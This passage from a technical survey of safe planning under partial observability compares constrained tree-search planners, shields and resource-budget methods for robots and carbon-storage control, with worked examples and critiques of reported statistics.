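| Lidar Roomba (0.1) | 50 | 5.23 ± 0.67; 0.020 ± 0.019 | −4.57 ± 0.19; 0.000 | −4.55 ± 0.20; 0.000 |

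COBeTS earned the most reward on every task and met every budget on average. But CPFT-DPW also met every budget, so these results are mainly evidence that options help a planner complete its task.

The difference is clearest in Bumper Roomba. If the ± figures are standard errors, as they appear to be, CPFT-DPW's value of 0.00 means that it earned practically the same reward in all 50 runs, evidently without ever reaching the goal. Jamgochian and colleagues explain that the planners without options couldn't search far enough ahead to localise and reach the goal, so they wandered and lost points for each step.

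In LightDark, COBeTS probably found the goal in every run. Correctly declaring arrival after five moves earns about 72 points, so an average of 68.6 is close to the best achievable. A single wrong declaration at that stage would have raised the standard error to at least 1.4, twice the reported value.

Part of this lead may come from how the other planners were set up, since Stocco and colleagues later earned about 30 points in LightDark without options. COBeTS also benefited from options written by people. LocalizeSafe already includes going to the light first, a strategy the other planners had to find. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that writing such options requires knowing in advance how the robot should behave.

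### What the average costs can hide

The mean cost of 0.038 ± 0.038 in Bumper Roomba is within the budget of 0.1, but one of the 50 runs must have cost about 1.9, or 19 times the budget. This is an inference from the published figures, because Jamgochian and colleagues don't report individual runs. When costs are never negative, the standard error equals the mean only if a single run accounts for the entire cost. Because the figures are rounded, other runs could have contributed a very small amount.

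CPFT-DPW's cost in the same task also suggests a single bad run, with a cost of about 1.8. COBeTS's result in Lidar Roomba is consistent with one run having a cost of about 1, and its result in LightDark is consistent with about three robots in 100 each spending one step above 12.

None of this violates a constraint on average cost, but one bad run in 50 is weak evidence that the true average is within budget. If runs like this happened 5.3% of the time, the expected cost would be exactly 0.1, and there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing at most one of them in 50 runs.

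The evidence for the storage task is weaker still. A planner with a 25% chance of causing a leak in each run would get through ten runs without one about 6% of the time. CPOMCPOW's average of 10⁻⁵ probably comes mostly from one leak of about 10⁻⁴ units. Leaks of that size meet the budget of 10⁻⁶ only if they happen in at most 1% of runs, and it would take about 300 runs without a leak to be reasonably confident of that. In Stocco and colleagues' version of the task, planners without options leaked in eight or nine runs out of ten, so whether a planner completes ten runs without a leak also depends on the settings.

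Reporting how many runs exceeded the budget would help. *POMDPPlanners* (2026), a software package for comparing planners, reports violation rates alongside rewards for its riskier test problems. It includes LightDark and RockSample but no carbon dioxide storage task.

### When there are more options than moves

To test whether adding options would quickly make COBeTS's smaller tree too wide, Jamgochian and colleagues increased the number of options in LightDark far beyond its seven basic actions, with 50 runs at each setting. In one version, the extra options localised the robot to different levels of certainty. In the other, each extra option made three randomly chosen moves. COBeTS still earned high rewards in both versions, and the researchers report that its costs stayed within budget.

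In the version with random moves, the robot has six moves other than declaring arrival, so there are 216 possible sequences of three. From the starting belief, 77 of these, more than a third, exceed the budget of 0.1 on their own, if each option's moves are fixed in advance and the cost is incurred on landing. With these unsafe options available, the anytime guarantee doesn't apply, so the multiplier and the final check on estimated cost had to steer the robot away from them. They apparently did, although with a full search rather than only a few queries.

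### Later work on storage and safe options

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero on the same kind of storage problem with 100 runs, ten times as many as for COBeTS. They limited the probability of any leak to 5% and trained a neural network to estimate it, so nobody had to write safe options. The planner earned 2.62, and carbon dioxide leaked in 5% of runs. That leak rate matches the limit, but five leaks in 100 runs are consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

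Two variants of the planner show the trade-off between reward and safety in this task. One used only the estimated probability of failure, and it never caused a leak but earned no reward. The other searched without the neural network and caused a leak in every run. It earned the highest reward, 6.87, because leaks no longer reduced the reward. These rewards aren't directly comparable with those of COBeTS, which had a different constraint.

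Real reservoirs are also much harder to simulate. Corso and colleagues say that a realistic simulation can take hours for a single step, so they used a two-dimensional model in which gas only rises and spills. They used 5,000 queries per search. If each query needed just one hour-long simulation, choosing an action would take about seven months on one machine.

*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (Fotias and Gaganis, 2026) avoids this by training a controller in advance with a detailed simulator. The controller sets the rates of three wells that inject carbon dioxide and eight that remove salt water to relieve pressure. It makes 20 decisions, each covering two years. The simulator tracks pressure and gas throughout the rock, but the controller receives only readings from the wells. A controller that used past readings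 did almost as well as one given the full state of the reservoir.

They also trained controllers for a reservoir with a leak. The reward for this case includes a penalty when too much gas enters the leaking region, but there is no leakage budget. The method can therefore adapt to a leak, but it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on it during training or afterwards.

For robots, the learned safety scores of Ascari and colleagues could replace analysing each option by hand. Their options drive a simulated car to the next intersection, much as TurnAndGo drives a Roomba to the next wall. In one test, the car has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, as if it couldn't brake in time. A method that checked only the next move often detected pedestrians too late. Checking the whole option reduced violations by 98% when the safety estimates were trained beforehand, and by 75%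 when the car learned them while learning to drive.

On a larger map, the methods that chose single moves had few violations but never learned to reach the destination, much like CPFT-DPW in Bumper Roomba. The car's position was always known and its sensors made no errors, so neither test shows how well such estimates would work for a robot whose position is unknown.

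## Removing unsafe actions from the search

COBeTS needs people to write safe options, while Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner works with single actions. If an action leads to an unsafe belief in a simulated future, the planner deletes the action and removes its results from the tree. A shield also blocks unsafe actions, but engineers usually compute it before the robot starts moving.

### Deleting an action and correcting the averages

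Zhitnikov and Indelman require the robot to be safe with probability at least δ at every belief in the tree. A set of sample states represents each belief, so the check is a count of the samples in the danger zone. With 500 samples and δ = 0.9, at most 50 may lie there.

The planner runs this check whenever a simulation produces a new belief. If the belief fails, the planner deletes the action that led to it and every branch that follows that action. It does this even if other sensor readings after the same action led to safe beliefs, because the constraint has to hold after every reading.

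Unlike a rule that forbids actions with a high estimated cost, this check doesn't depend on noisy estimates of the future. If an unsafe action follows good ones, the planner removes the unsafe action and keeps the earlier ones.

The averages higher up the tree still include the deleted action's results, so the planner corrects them too. Suppose a robot can take a long route with a return of 6, or a short route that leads to a cliff. At the cliff it can walk along the edge for a return of 10 or go round for 4. The search has simulated the short route 100 times, 80 along the edge and 20 round it, so the average return is 8.8. A simulated reading then shows that the edge is unsafe. The planner subtracts the edge's 80 visits and its total return of 800, which leaves 20 visits with a total of 80. The short route's average drops to 4, and the planner now prefers the long route.

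Each node stores its total return, so the planner can make this subtraction at every level up to the root without recalculating the whole tree.

### How unsafe actions distort the choice of a safe one

If the planner merely stopped simulating the edge, its old results would stay in the average. It would take another 140 simulations, all with a return of 4, to bring the short route's average down to 6.

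A planner that checks the safety of only its next real action makes a lasting mistake. It keeps simulating the edge, so the short route's average approaches 10. The robot sets off on the short route, can't use the edge when it gets there, and ends up with 4. The replanning rover in Ho and colleagues' cave made the same kind of mistake when it approached a tunnel it would later refuse to enter.

With a cost multiplier, unsafe actions can distort the search in the opposite direction, because the cost of exploratory moves makes any place near a danger zone look bad. Zhitnikov and Indelman show this in a version of Lidar Roomba, with 70 runs and 1,000 queries per decision. Neither their planner nor CPFT-DPW collided, but CPFT-DPW moved as far from the danger zone as it could and never reached the goal. It typically finished about 29 units from the goal, compared with 7.5 for their planner. The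 budget in this test was zero, so CPFT-DPW's multiplier could rise but never fall, which probably made the problem worse.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also argue that correcting the tree is necessary in the limit. If there are infinitely many possible actions and each new sample has a fixed chance of being dangerous, the search never stops adding dangerous actions. This alone doesn't prove that the averages stay wrong, because the search visits low-scoring actions less and less often. The lasting errors come from dangerous actions that score well, such as walking along the cliff edge.

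### Checking the belief before the sensor reading

A search with few queries samples only a few of the possible readings after each action. If 5% of the possible readings would lead to an unsafe belief, and the tree contains five readings, there is a 77% chance that none of the five leads to an unsafe belief.

Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore also check the belief after the robot moves but before it gets a reading. The probability of being safe at that point is the average of the probabilities after each possible reading, including readings the search hasn't sampled. If this average is below δ, at least one reading must lead to an unsafe belief, so the planner deletes the action at once.

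The check can miss an unsafe outcome because it averages over readings. Suppose the threshold δ is 0.9 and two equally likely readings lead to safety probabilities of 1.0 and 0.85. The average is 0.925, so the action passes, even though the second outcome is below the threshold. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.80, the average would be 0.875 and the planner would reject the action, even if it had sampled only the good reading.

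The average limits the total probability of readings that lead to a safety probability below δ. If the average is m, that total is at most (1 − m)/(1 − δ), by Markov's inequality. For δ = 0.9, this bound is 75% when m = 0.925 and 10% when m = 0.99. When δ = 1, the check is exact for the next step, because an average of 1 means every reading leads to a safe belief.

The preprint tests this on a task in which a robot pushes a puck to a goal while keeping itself and the puck out of forbidden areas. The results below are for 20 runs at each setting, with 1,500 queries per decision.

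| Required safety δ | Check before the reading | Runs without a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |

At δ = 0.7, the extra check more than doubled the share of runs without a collision and reduced task success only slightly. At δ = 1, it prevented every collision, but the puck never reached the goal.

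With δ = 1 and without the check, the planner required every belief in its tree to be completely safe, but 80% of the runs still had a collision. The planner's sample of readings evidently left out too many dangerous ones.

### What the pruned tree guarantees

Whenever the search stops, its tree contains only actions that have passed every check so far. This anytime guarantee covers only the beliefs in the tree. An action that looks safe after 100 queries may be removed after 1,000, when the search finds a reading that makes the action fail a check.

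The limit also applies separately to each belief, so risk can build up over a run. One version of Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner accounts for this explicitly. If the robot is still working, it can't have entered the danger zone, so the planner removes the unsafe samples before simulating the next move. Each step then has a safety probability of at least δ, given that the robot was safe until then. For δ = 0.8 and 20 steps, this guarantees only about a 1% chance of staying safe for the whole run.

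In a test of this version with δ = 0.8, a robot mapping its surroundings among many tiny obstacles collided in 18 of 50 runs, which is far better than the guaranteed minimum but still often unsafe. The version that kept the unsafe samples got stuck because it deleted every action, including standing still, since a new reading could give more weight to samples already inside an obstacle. Removing those samples first makes standing still safe again, and the method relies on having a safe action.

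With unlimited search, the range of possible movements also matters. Suppose a robot's movement error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an obstacle is 0.5 away. One sample has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of hitting it. With 500 samples per belief, about one belief in 7,000 contains a collision, so at δ = 1 a long enough search will delete the action. A normal distribution has no largest possible error, so the same would eventually happen to every action, however far away the obstacle was. Some actions can remain only if the starting belief and the robot's movements both have bounded ranges. That is a reasonable assumption for a real robot, which can move only a limited distance in one step.

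Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that one version of their planner converges to the best value achievable under the constraint. After n visits, the chance that the value estimate is off by more than a given amount is at most C·exp(−c·nᵝ), for some positive constants C, c and β. They call this an exponential rate, but it can be slow if β is small. With C = c = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 14% after 1,000 visits and 2% after a million.

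The convergence rate applies only to reward. The proof assumes that the sampled check converges to the true constraint, and gives no rate for that convergence. It also requires bounded rewards and a sampler that keeps finding nearly optimal actions, and it treats the samples as the true belief. The version in the theorem has no rollouts and uses a different exploration rule from the one in the experiments, so the experiments don't test that version directly.

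### Short searches in a dangerous LightDark

The clearest test of early stopping uses a harder version of LightDark, with only 15 queries per decision. The robot starts somewhere between 6 and 8 and has to stop near zero. A cliff lies at −0.75, and a pit around the light runs from 1 to 3. The safe ground near the goal is only 1.75 units wide, but the starting belief is 2 units wide, so no single jump to it is safe from every possible starting position.

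CPFT-DPW crashed in 16 of 70 runs, while Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner crashed in none of its 70. Its true crash rate could still be as high as about 4%, but the difference between the planners is too large to be chance.

The safer planner had a worse average return (−115 compared with −76), so Zhitnikov and Indelman's claim that their approach also consistently finds actions with better returns doesn't hold here. The reward contains no penalty for crashing, so a planner that jumps for the goal can score well even when it falls into the pit.

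### Learning the probability of failure

ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, limits the probability of failure over a whole run. It trains its neural network on complete runs, each marked as a failure or a success. If an action has a 2% chance of failing immediately and the network predicts a 5% chance of failing later, the total failure probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. The search averages these totals at each node.

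The planner allows an action only if its average is at or below the current threshold. With a target of 1%, the threshold rises by 0.99η after each estimate above it and falls by 0.01η after each estimate at or below it, where η is a step size. The planner also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimate among the actions it has tried.

The update rule comes from a statistical method with a convergence guarantee. If the threshold converges, its increases and decreases must balance, which happens when 1% of the risk estimates are above it. This controls how often an explored action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't ensure that the robot fails in at most 1% of runs. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold can lead to deviations from the target.

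Their tests suggest that a fixed threshold is worse. In their version of LightDark, where the robot fails if it stops outside the goal, ConstrainedZero failed in one of 100 runs, while a version of ConstrainedZero trained with a fixed threshold of 1% failed in 66. In the carbon dioxide task, the fixed threshold raised the share of runs with a leak from 5% to 69%.

The reason may be the way the planner enforces the limit. It gives every forbidden action a score of zero. If all actions exceed a fixed limit, they tie, and the planner no longer takes risk into account. An adaptive threshold still allows the action with the lowest estimated risk.

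One failure in 100 runs matches the 1% target, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. ConstrainedZero still did better than BetaZero, a similar planner that subtracts a penalty for failure. Moss and colleagues tried penalties between 10 and 1,000 in LightDark, and none gave as good a combination of safety and reward as ConstrainedZero.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that ConstrainedZero doesn't remove the results of unsafe actions from its search tree. As the estimates improve, an action that seemed safe may turn out to be dangerous, but its past results remain in the averages. They also point out that a network trained on simulations may be wrong about the real world by an unknown amount.

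### Winning regions

Undurti and How (2010), in *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs*, were early to use cost bounds computed in advance to guide a search during execution. They constrained the expected total cost, and Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) point out in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* that such methods can't completely prevent actions that violate the constraint.

Many shields enforce a stricter rule, that the robot must reach its goal with probability one and enter an unsafe state with probability zero. Such a shield stores a "winning region", which contains the situations from which some policy can achieve this. It allows an action only if every situation that might follow is also in the region.

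This rule depends only on which states the robot might be in, not how likely each one is. A robot with a 99% chance of being in the kitchen and a 1% chance of being in the hall has the same possible states as one with a 50% chance of each. If an action is unsafe in the hall, both robots have a positive chance of an accident, so the shield must block it for both.

In Sheng and colleagues' example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. If it might be in the second or third cell of the top row, moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth. The fifth cell contains an obstacle, so the shield blocks the move, and it would do so even if the chance of moving two cells were one in a million.

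Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) stress in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that the winning region doesn't depend on the exact transition probabilities or the rewards. Engineers need to know only which transitions and observations are possible. If their model includes transitions that never happen, the shield is more cautious than necessary. If the model leaves out a transition that does happen, the guarantee fails.

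Requiring safety with probability one also avoids the problem with unsampled readings. A reading can rule out possible states but can't add any. If none of the possible states after a move is unsafe, none will be unsafe after the next reading, even if the search never sampled that reading.

The robot can still get into a dead end, where it is safe for the moment but has no safe way to continue. Suppose it is in one of two corridors that look identical. In one, it must go left to avoid a cliff, and in the other it must go right. Each position would be winning if the robot knew where it was, but the set of both is not, because either turn could take it over the cliff. The shield has to block any earlier action that might leave the robot unable to tell which corridor it is in.

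Finding every winning set is hard because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of cells. A grid with 37 cells has about 137 billion non-empty sets of cells, although many can never occur. Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to find a large winning region, which may not contain every winning set.

A shield also can't make the robot finish its task. It keeps a route to the goal open, but the robot may take any number of steps to get there.

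### Adding a shield to POMCP

Sheng and colleagues add shields to POMCP in two ways. One checks the actions at the root before each search and removes those that could leave the winning region. The other checks every action during the simulations and removes a branch as soon as it leads outside the region.

In the rock problems, the robot must avoid sampling dangerous rocks. Each version ran ten times per problem, with 40,000 simulations per decision. Every shielded version avoided unsafe states completely. The table shows results for shields built from smaller parts.

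| Problem | States | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield at root only | Reward, shield throughout search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 grid | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 grid | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 grid | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

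The two shields are equally safe here, but the root-only version earned much less reward in the rock problems. Its simulations include moves that the shield will forbid later, so it makes plans that the robot can't carry out, such as taking the short route to the cliff.

Shielding throughout the search usually reduced the reward only slightly, and increased it in two of the rock problems, but in the largest problem the reward fell by almost half. Planning also took longer in most cases. In the largest problem, the time per step rose from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds, which is still fast enough for many robots.

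The shield's theoretical guarantee depends on knowing every possible state. POMCP's samples can miss a rare state, and the shield could then approve an action that is unsafe in that state. Sheng and colleagues say that a large enough set of samples makes the method safe. In a problem with finitely many states, one can also track the set of possible states exactly, without samples.

Some shields give up guaranteed safety in exchange for simpler rules. Sheng and colleagues describe one by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli in which an expert writes a template such as "move fast only if the aisle is probably clear". The method then learns the threshold for "probably" from the robot's past behaviour. For example, it may find that the robot usually moves fast when the chance of clutter is below 7%. The resulting rule can block unusual actions, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ones are safe.

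### Building a shield from smaller parts

Computing one shield for a whole map soon becomes too slow. Sheng and colleagues allowed an hour, which wasn't enough for the two larger rock problems. They therefore divide a map into rooms and work backwards from the goal, first finding the winning region of the room that contains it. An exit from a neighbouring room then counts as a success only if it leads into that region.

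This division can make the shield too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can reach the goal safely from a cell only by first going back into the previous room. The shield for the whole map accepts this cell, but the divided shield rejects it because neither room's calculation covers the complete route.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also divide the model into parts, which can be areas of a map or separate concerns such as fuel and collisions. Each part has its own shield, and the robot may take only the actions that all of them allow. Carr and colleagues prove that if the parts together cover every state, no allowed action can lead to an unsafe state.

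That theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will always have an allowed action. Each part's calculation stops at its border and assumes the robot can stay forever in the first cell beyond it. Suppose that cell is safe but every move from it might hit an obstacle. The shield for the first room lets the robot enter, and the shield for the next room then blocks every move. Sheng and colleagues' backward calculation keeps the robot out of such a cell, because the cell isn't in the next room's winning region. The robot could also get stuck if it might be in either of two rooms, and one room's shield allows only left while the other's allows only right.

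Carr and colleagues report these times for computing the shields. In Evade, an agent with limited vision has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before the robot escapes.

| Problem | States in whole model | One shield | Shield from parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
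| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 seconds |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 seconds |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a shield is to compute. A shield for 257 states in Obstacle took four times as long to compute as one for 10,368 states in Evade. The agent in Obstacle can see only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so it can confuse almost any two cells.

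Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but these timings show a smaller gain. Among the models with a listed size, the largest that needed the new method is about five times as large as the largest that the old method could handle.

These shields are mainly used to protect an agent while it learns. The agent can try any allowed action from its first episode, and a correct shield keeps each attempt safe. The learning bounds in earlier sections, by contrast, permit some violations. The shield should stay in place after training, because an agent that keeps exploring could still choose an unsafe action, and its reward may be higher for taking a small risk than for making a long detour.

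### Controlling the belief without a search tree

Vahs and colleagues, in their work of March 2026, argue that a single tree search is badly suited to both safety and long-term planning. Avoiding a collision may require a new command many times a second, while finding out where the robot is can take much longer. They use three controllers instead:

1. A reference controller steers the robot's average estimated position towards the goal.
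2. An information-gathering controller changes this command as little as possible while reducing the robot's uncertainty.
3. The safety filter corrects the result if it would put too much of the belief at risk.

To measure uncertainty, the robot sorts its sample states by distance from their average. With 999 samples, the distance to the 950th is the radius of a ball that contains the true state with at least 95% probability. The robot counts as localised when this radius is small enough.

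The information-gathering controller uses a function W that is positive until the robot is localised. At each step, the controller chooses a command that makes the expected next value of W at most c times its present value, where c is below 1. With c = 0.9, the expected value after ten steps is at most 35% of its initial value. Vahs and colleagues learn W by reinforcement learning, because nobody knows how to write W down for most robots.

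The theorem about reaching the goal holds only in the limit. As the number of steps grows without bound, the probability of being in the goal region approaches a value of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of localisation error. The theorem requires a function W with the right properties and a reference controller that can reach the goal whenever the position estimate is accurate enough.

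The safety guarantee, by contrast, applies over a finite time. It limits the risk in each interval between measurements, provided that a safe enough control always exists. Both guarantees assume that the samples are independent draws from the true belief, which is only approximately true of an ordinary particle filter with finitely many samples.

The theorem about reaching the goal applies to the information-gathering controller's commands before the safety filter changes them. If the filter keeps overriding those commands, the robot may never arrive, as in the simulation where it stood still until time ran out.

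## Resource budgets that no single run may exceed

McMahan and Zhu use the example of a car's fuel to argue that some budgets have to hold in every run. A car with a 40-litre tank can run out of fuel on a route that burns 30 litres on average if heavy traffic sometimes raises the figure to 50. Their constraint therefore keeps the total actually spent within the budget B after every step of every run.

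### Remembering how much is gone

Suppose a van has a 5-litre tank. Driving from the depot to a customer uses 1 litre in light traffic and 3 litres in heavy traffic, with equal probability. The van can then drive straight home, which uses 2 litres, or make a second delivery on the way home, which uses 4 litres in total. The second delivery earns 10 points, even if the van runs out of fuel afterwards.

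| Rule at the customer's | Average fuel needed | Runs that need more than 5 litres | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go straight home | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| Deliver only if the first road used 1 litre | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Always make the second delivery | 6 | 50% | 10 |

The coin toss and the rule based on the fuel gauge both use 5 litres on average and earn 5 points, so an average budget of 5 litres allows both. But the coin toss sometimes needs 7 litres from a 5-litre tank.

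The gauge rule works only because it takes into account how much fuel the van has used. A policy that depends on location alone must always send the van straight home, since there is sometimes too little fuel for the second delivery. Even if the delivery were worth 1,000 points, that policy would earn nothing. McMahan and Zhu use a similar two-step example to prove that a policy that ignores how much of the budget has been used can lose any amount of reward.

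They solve this by including the total used so far in the state. The van's "customer" state becomes two states, (customer, 1 litre used) and (customer, 3 litres used). The van can make deliveries or drive home in the 1-litre state, but can only drive home in the 3-litre state. The planner starts from (depot, 0) and works forwards, adding the states that the agent could reach by actions that cannot break the budget at that step. Any ordinary planning method can then solve the enlarged problem.

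The agent does not need to remember when it spent the fuel, and it never has to choose actions at random, just as it never has to under Ho and colleagues' recursive limit.

### Affordable steps that lead to a dead end

Now suppose the van can first deliver a parcel near the depot, which earns 3 points and uses 2 litres. It has enough fuel for this and for the drive to the customer afterwards, which brings the total to at most 5 litres. But if traffic is heavy, the van reaches the customer with an empty tank and still has to get home.

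A van stranded at a customer's location has still kept to its fuel budget if parking there counts as a zero-cost action. McMahan and Zhu show that when every state has a zero-cost action, checking one step ahead is enough, because every total that passes the check belongs to some policy that stays within the budget for the whole task.

Without an action that uses none of the budget, the forward check lets in dead ends, and the planner must find them by working backwards. It gives (customer, 5 litres used) a value of minus infinity because every action there would exceed the budget. Any earlier action with a chance of leading to that state gets the same value, so the planner rejects the parcel near the depot, which an agent that looks only one step ahead would have accepted.

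### Why exact planning is hard

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step, the agent decides whether to take one item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost and the bag's capacity is the budget, so the best policy is the best way to pack the bag. The resulting planning problem has only one state, two actions and no randomness.

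With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose a robot has two equal batteries and must power each job on a list from one or the other. If the batteries together hold exactly enough energy, the robot has to split the jobs into two groups with equal totals, which is another standard hard problem, called Partition.

Planning is hard when the agent might reach many different totals. With 20 take-or-leave decisions, there can be over a million. If each action uses a whole number of litres and the tank holds 40, there are at most 41 totals, and planning is fast. More generally, for a fixed number of budgets, the exact method takes polynomial time if the number of digits needed to write the amount each action uses grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

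For other problems, the planner can round the running total down to a multiple of a small unit. If the unit is ε/H, where H is the number of steps, the rounding errors add up to at most ε. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best safe policy, and no run uses more than B + ε. With a 40-litre tank, 20 steps and an allowance ε of 1 litre, the unit is 0.05 litres and there are about 800 totals to consider. A unit of εB/H gives a limit of B(1 + ε) instead. Both versions need a bound on how much a single step can use.

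In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation with a 10% allowance took about two seconds for 100 steps.

A user who can't accept any overspending can plan with a budget of B − ε, so that spending stays within B despite the errors. This often reduces the reward only slightly, and in the knapsack tests the strict version earned almost as much as the one that could overspend. But a small cut in the budget can remove every safe policy. The van needs 5 litres to get to the customer and home in heavy traffic, so a planner working with 4.9 litres would report that the trip is impossible.

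McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, avoids this problem by rounding rewards instead of costs. The algorithm finds the smallest budget that achieves each level of expected reward, then picks the highest level whose budget is within B. Rounding affects only the reward, so the policy never exceeds B and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

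The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards are not extremely large, but its time bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. Doubling both the steps and the states multiplies the bound by 4,096. The algorithm also handles only one budget of this kind, as the result about two batteries suggests.

### What hiding the state and the cost changes

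All of these results assume that the agent sees the state and every cost. The van's driver does not need to see the traffic, because the fuel gauge shows how much fuel the van used on the first road. If the gauge is broken and the driver can't judge the traffic, the driver can't tell whether the van has used 1 litre or 3. The van has enough fuel for the second delivery in one case but not in the other, so it must go straight home, and its average reward falls from 5 to 0.

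When the agent can't observe how much of a resource it uses, an action is safe only if the remaining budget covers it in every combination of state and past resource use consistent with the agent's history. As with winning regions, safety depends on which combinations are possible, not on how likely they are.

Hiding the fuel level greatly increases the number of sets of possible states the planner may have to consider. With ten places and six fuel levels, there are 60 combinations of place and level, which form about 10¹⁸ sets. If the fuel gauge works, the planner needs to track only the set of possible places and one known fuel level, which gives about 6,000 cases. For this reason, most methods for hidden states assume a working gauge.

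### Guaranteeing a minimum payoff

In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016) maximise expected reward while requiring every possible run to earn at least a threshold t. If every reward is a negated cost, a threshold of −B gives each run a budget of B.

In their example, a robot has to mine ore that is one of two types, and type 1 is 90% likely. Success earns a reward of 100, and the discount factor is 0.5. The robot has a special tool for each type, which fails catastrophically on the other type. It also has a safe tool, which works 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, and a sensor, which identifies the ore but takes one step to use.

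| Plan | Expected payoff | Guaranteed payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the tool for type 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe tool up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Try the safe tool once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Use the sensor first | 25 | 25 |

Suppose the threshold is 12. The robot may try the safe tool once. If that fails, its belief about the ore stays the same, because the tool is equally likely to fail on both types, but discounting has doubled the amount it still has to earn, from 12 to 24. Using the sensor now guarantees 25, while another failed attempt would reduce the guarantee to 12.5, so the robot has to use the sensor. The right action depends on the remaining target as well as the belief, just as the van's right action depends on the fuel it has used.

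Before the robot starts, their planner, G-POMCP, calculates for each set of states that the robot might be unable to tell apart the highest payoff a policy can guarantee, as if an opponent chose every random outcome. It then runs POMCP but considers only actions whose guaranteed payoff covers the remaining target.

The search can stop after any number of simulations, because every action it can choose is safe. Errors in the particle filter don't affect safety either, since the planner tracks the set of possible states separately and exactly. The advance calculation can also stop early. If rewards are never negative, its unfinished results are too low, so a planner using them may rule out a safe action but will never allow an unsafe one. The planner can use these results as soon as the value for the starting belief reaches t.

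All this requires the robot to know how much reward it has collected so far. If rewards are hidden, Chatterjee and colleagues show that calculating the exact guarantee is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in automata theory. A planner can still use an underestimate, but it will then act more cautiously.

In a RockSample problem with 10,207 states, the advance calculation took about three minutes and each decision took less than a second. The average payoff stayed near 15.7 when the threshold, the minimum payoff guaranteed in every run, was at most 6, and fell to 11.3 when it was above 6.5. In a maze problem, raising the threshold from 0 to 5,150 reduced the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161, or by only 14%.

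### Accepting a small risk

A threshold that cannot be guaranteed may still be met in most runs. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, let the payoff fall below the threshold with probability at most α. Their planner, RAMCP, also builds on POMCP.

RAMCP counts a possible future as a failure until a simulation shows how to reach the threshold in it. The risk estimate therefore starts at 100% and falls as the search finds successes. If an action can lead to ten equally likely observations and the search has found a sure way to succeed after seven of them, the estimate is 30%.

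This gives one guarantee that holds when the search stops early and another that holds only in the limit. If u is the risk estimate after the first search, the chance of ending below the threshold is at most the larger of u and the user's limit α. If u is above α, RAMCP can report that it has not confirmed that limit, and it chooses the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The limit α is guaranteed only as search time grows without bound, and only if some policy can meet it.

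An earlier planner, RAO*, assigns little risk to futures it has not explored. In an example from the RAMCP paper, it stops early with a plan whose estimated risk is 25% but whose true risk is 75%, above the limit of two-thirds.

Allowing some risk of exceeding the budget makes randomized policies useful again, as they are under an average budget. In one maze problem with α at 0.41, the average reward was 1,167 for randomized policies and 645 for deterministic ones.

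However, the limit applies only to the risk calculated at the start of the run. The carbon dioxide operator who ignores a warning that occurs in 10% of runs would satisfy a 10% limit, even though a leak is certain once the warning appears.

RAMCP and G-POMCP also both limit a discounted total, which is a drawback for fuel. A litre burned late in the trip counts for less than one burned at the start, even though it uses just as much of the tank.

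### Shields for batteries and fuel tanks

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, model the agent's resource level directly. Every action uses a whole number of units, and certain places, such as charging stations, refill the supply completely. The agent must never run out and must reach its goal with probability one, at the lowest expected cost.

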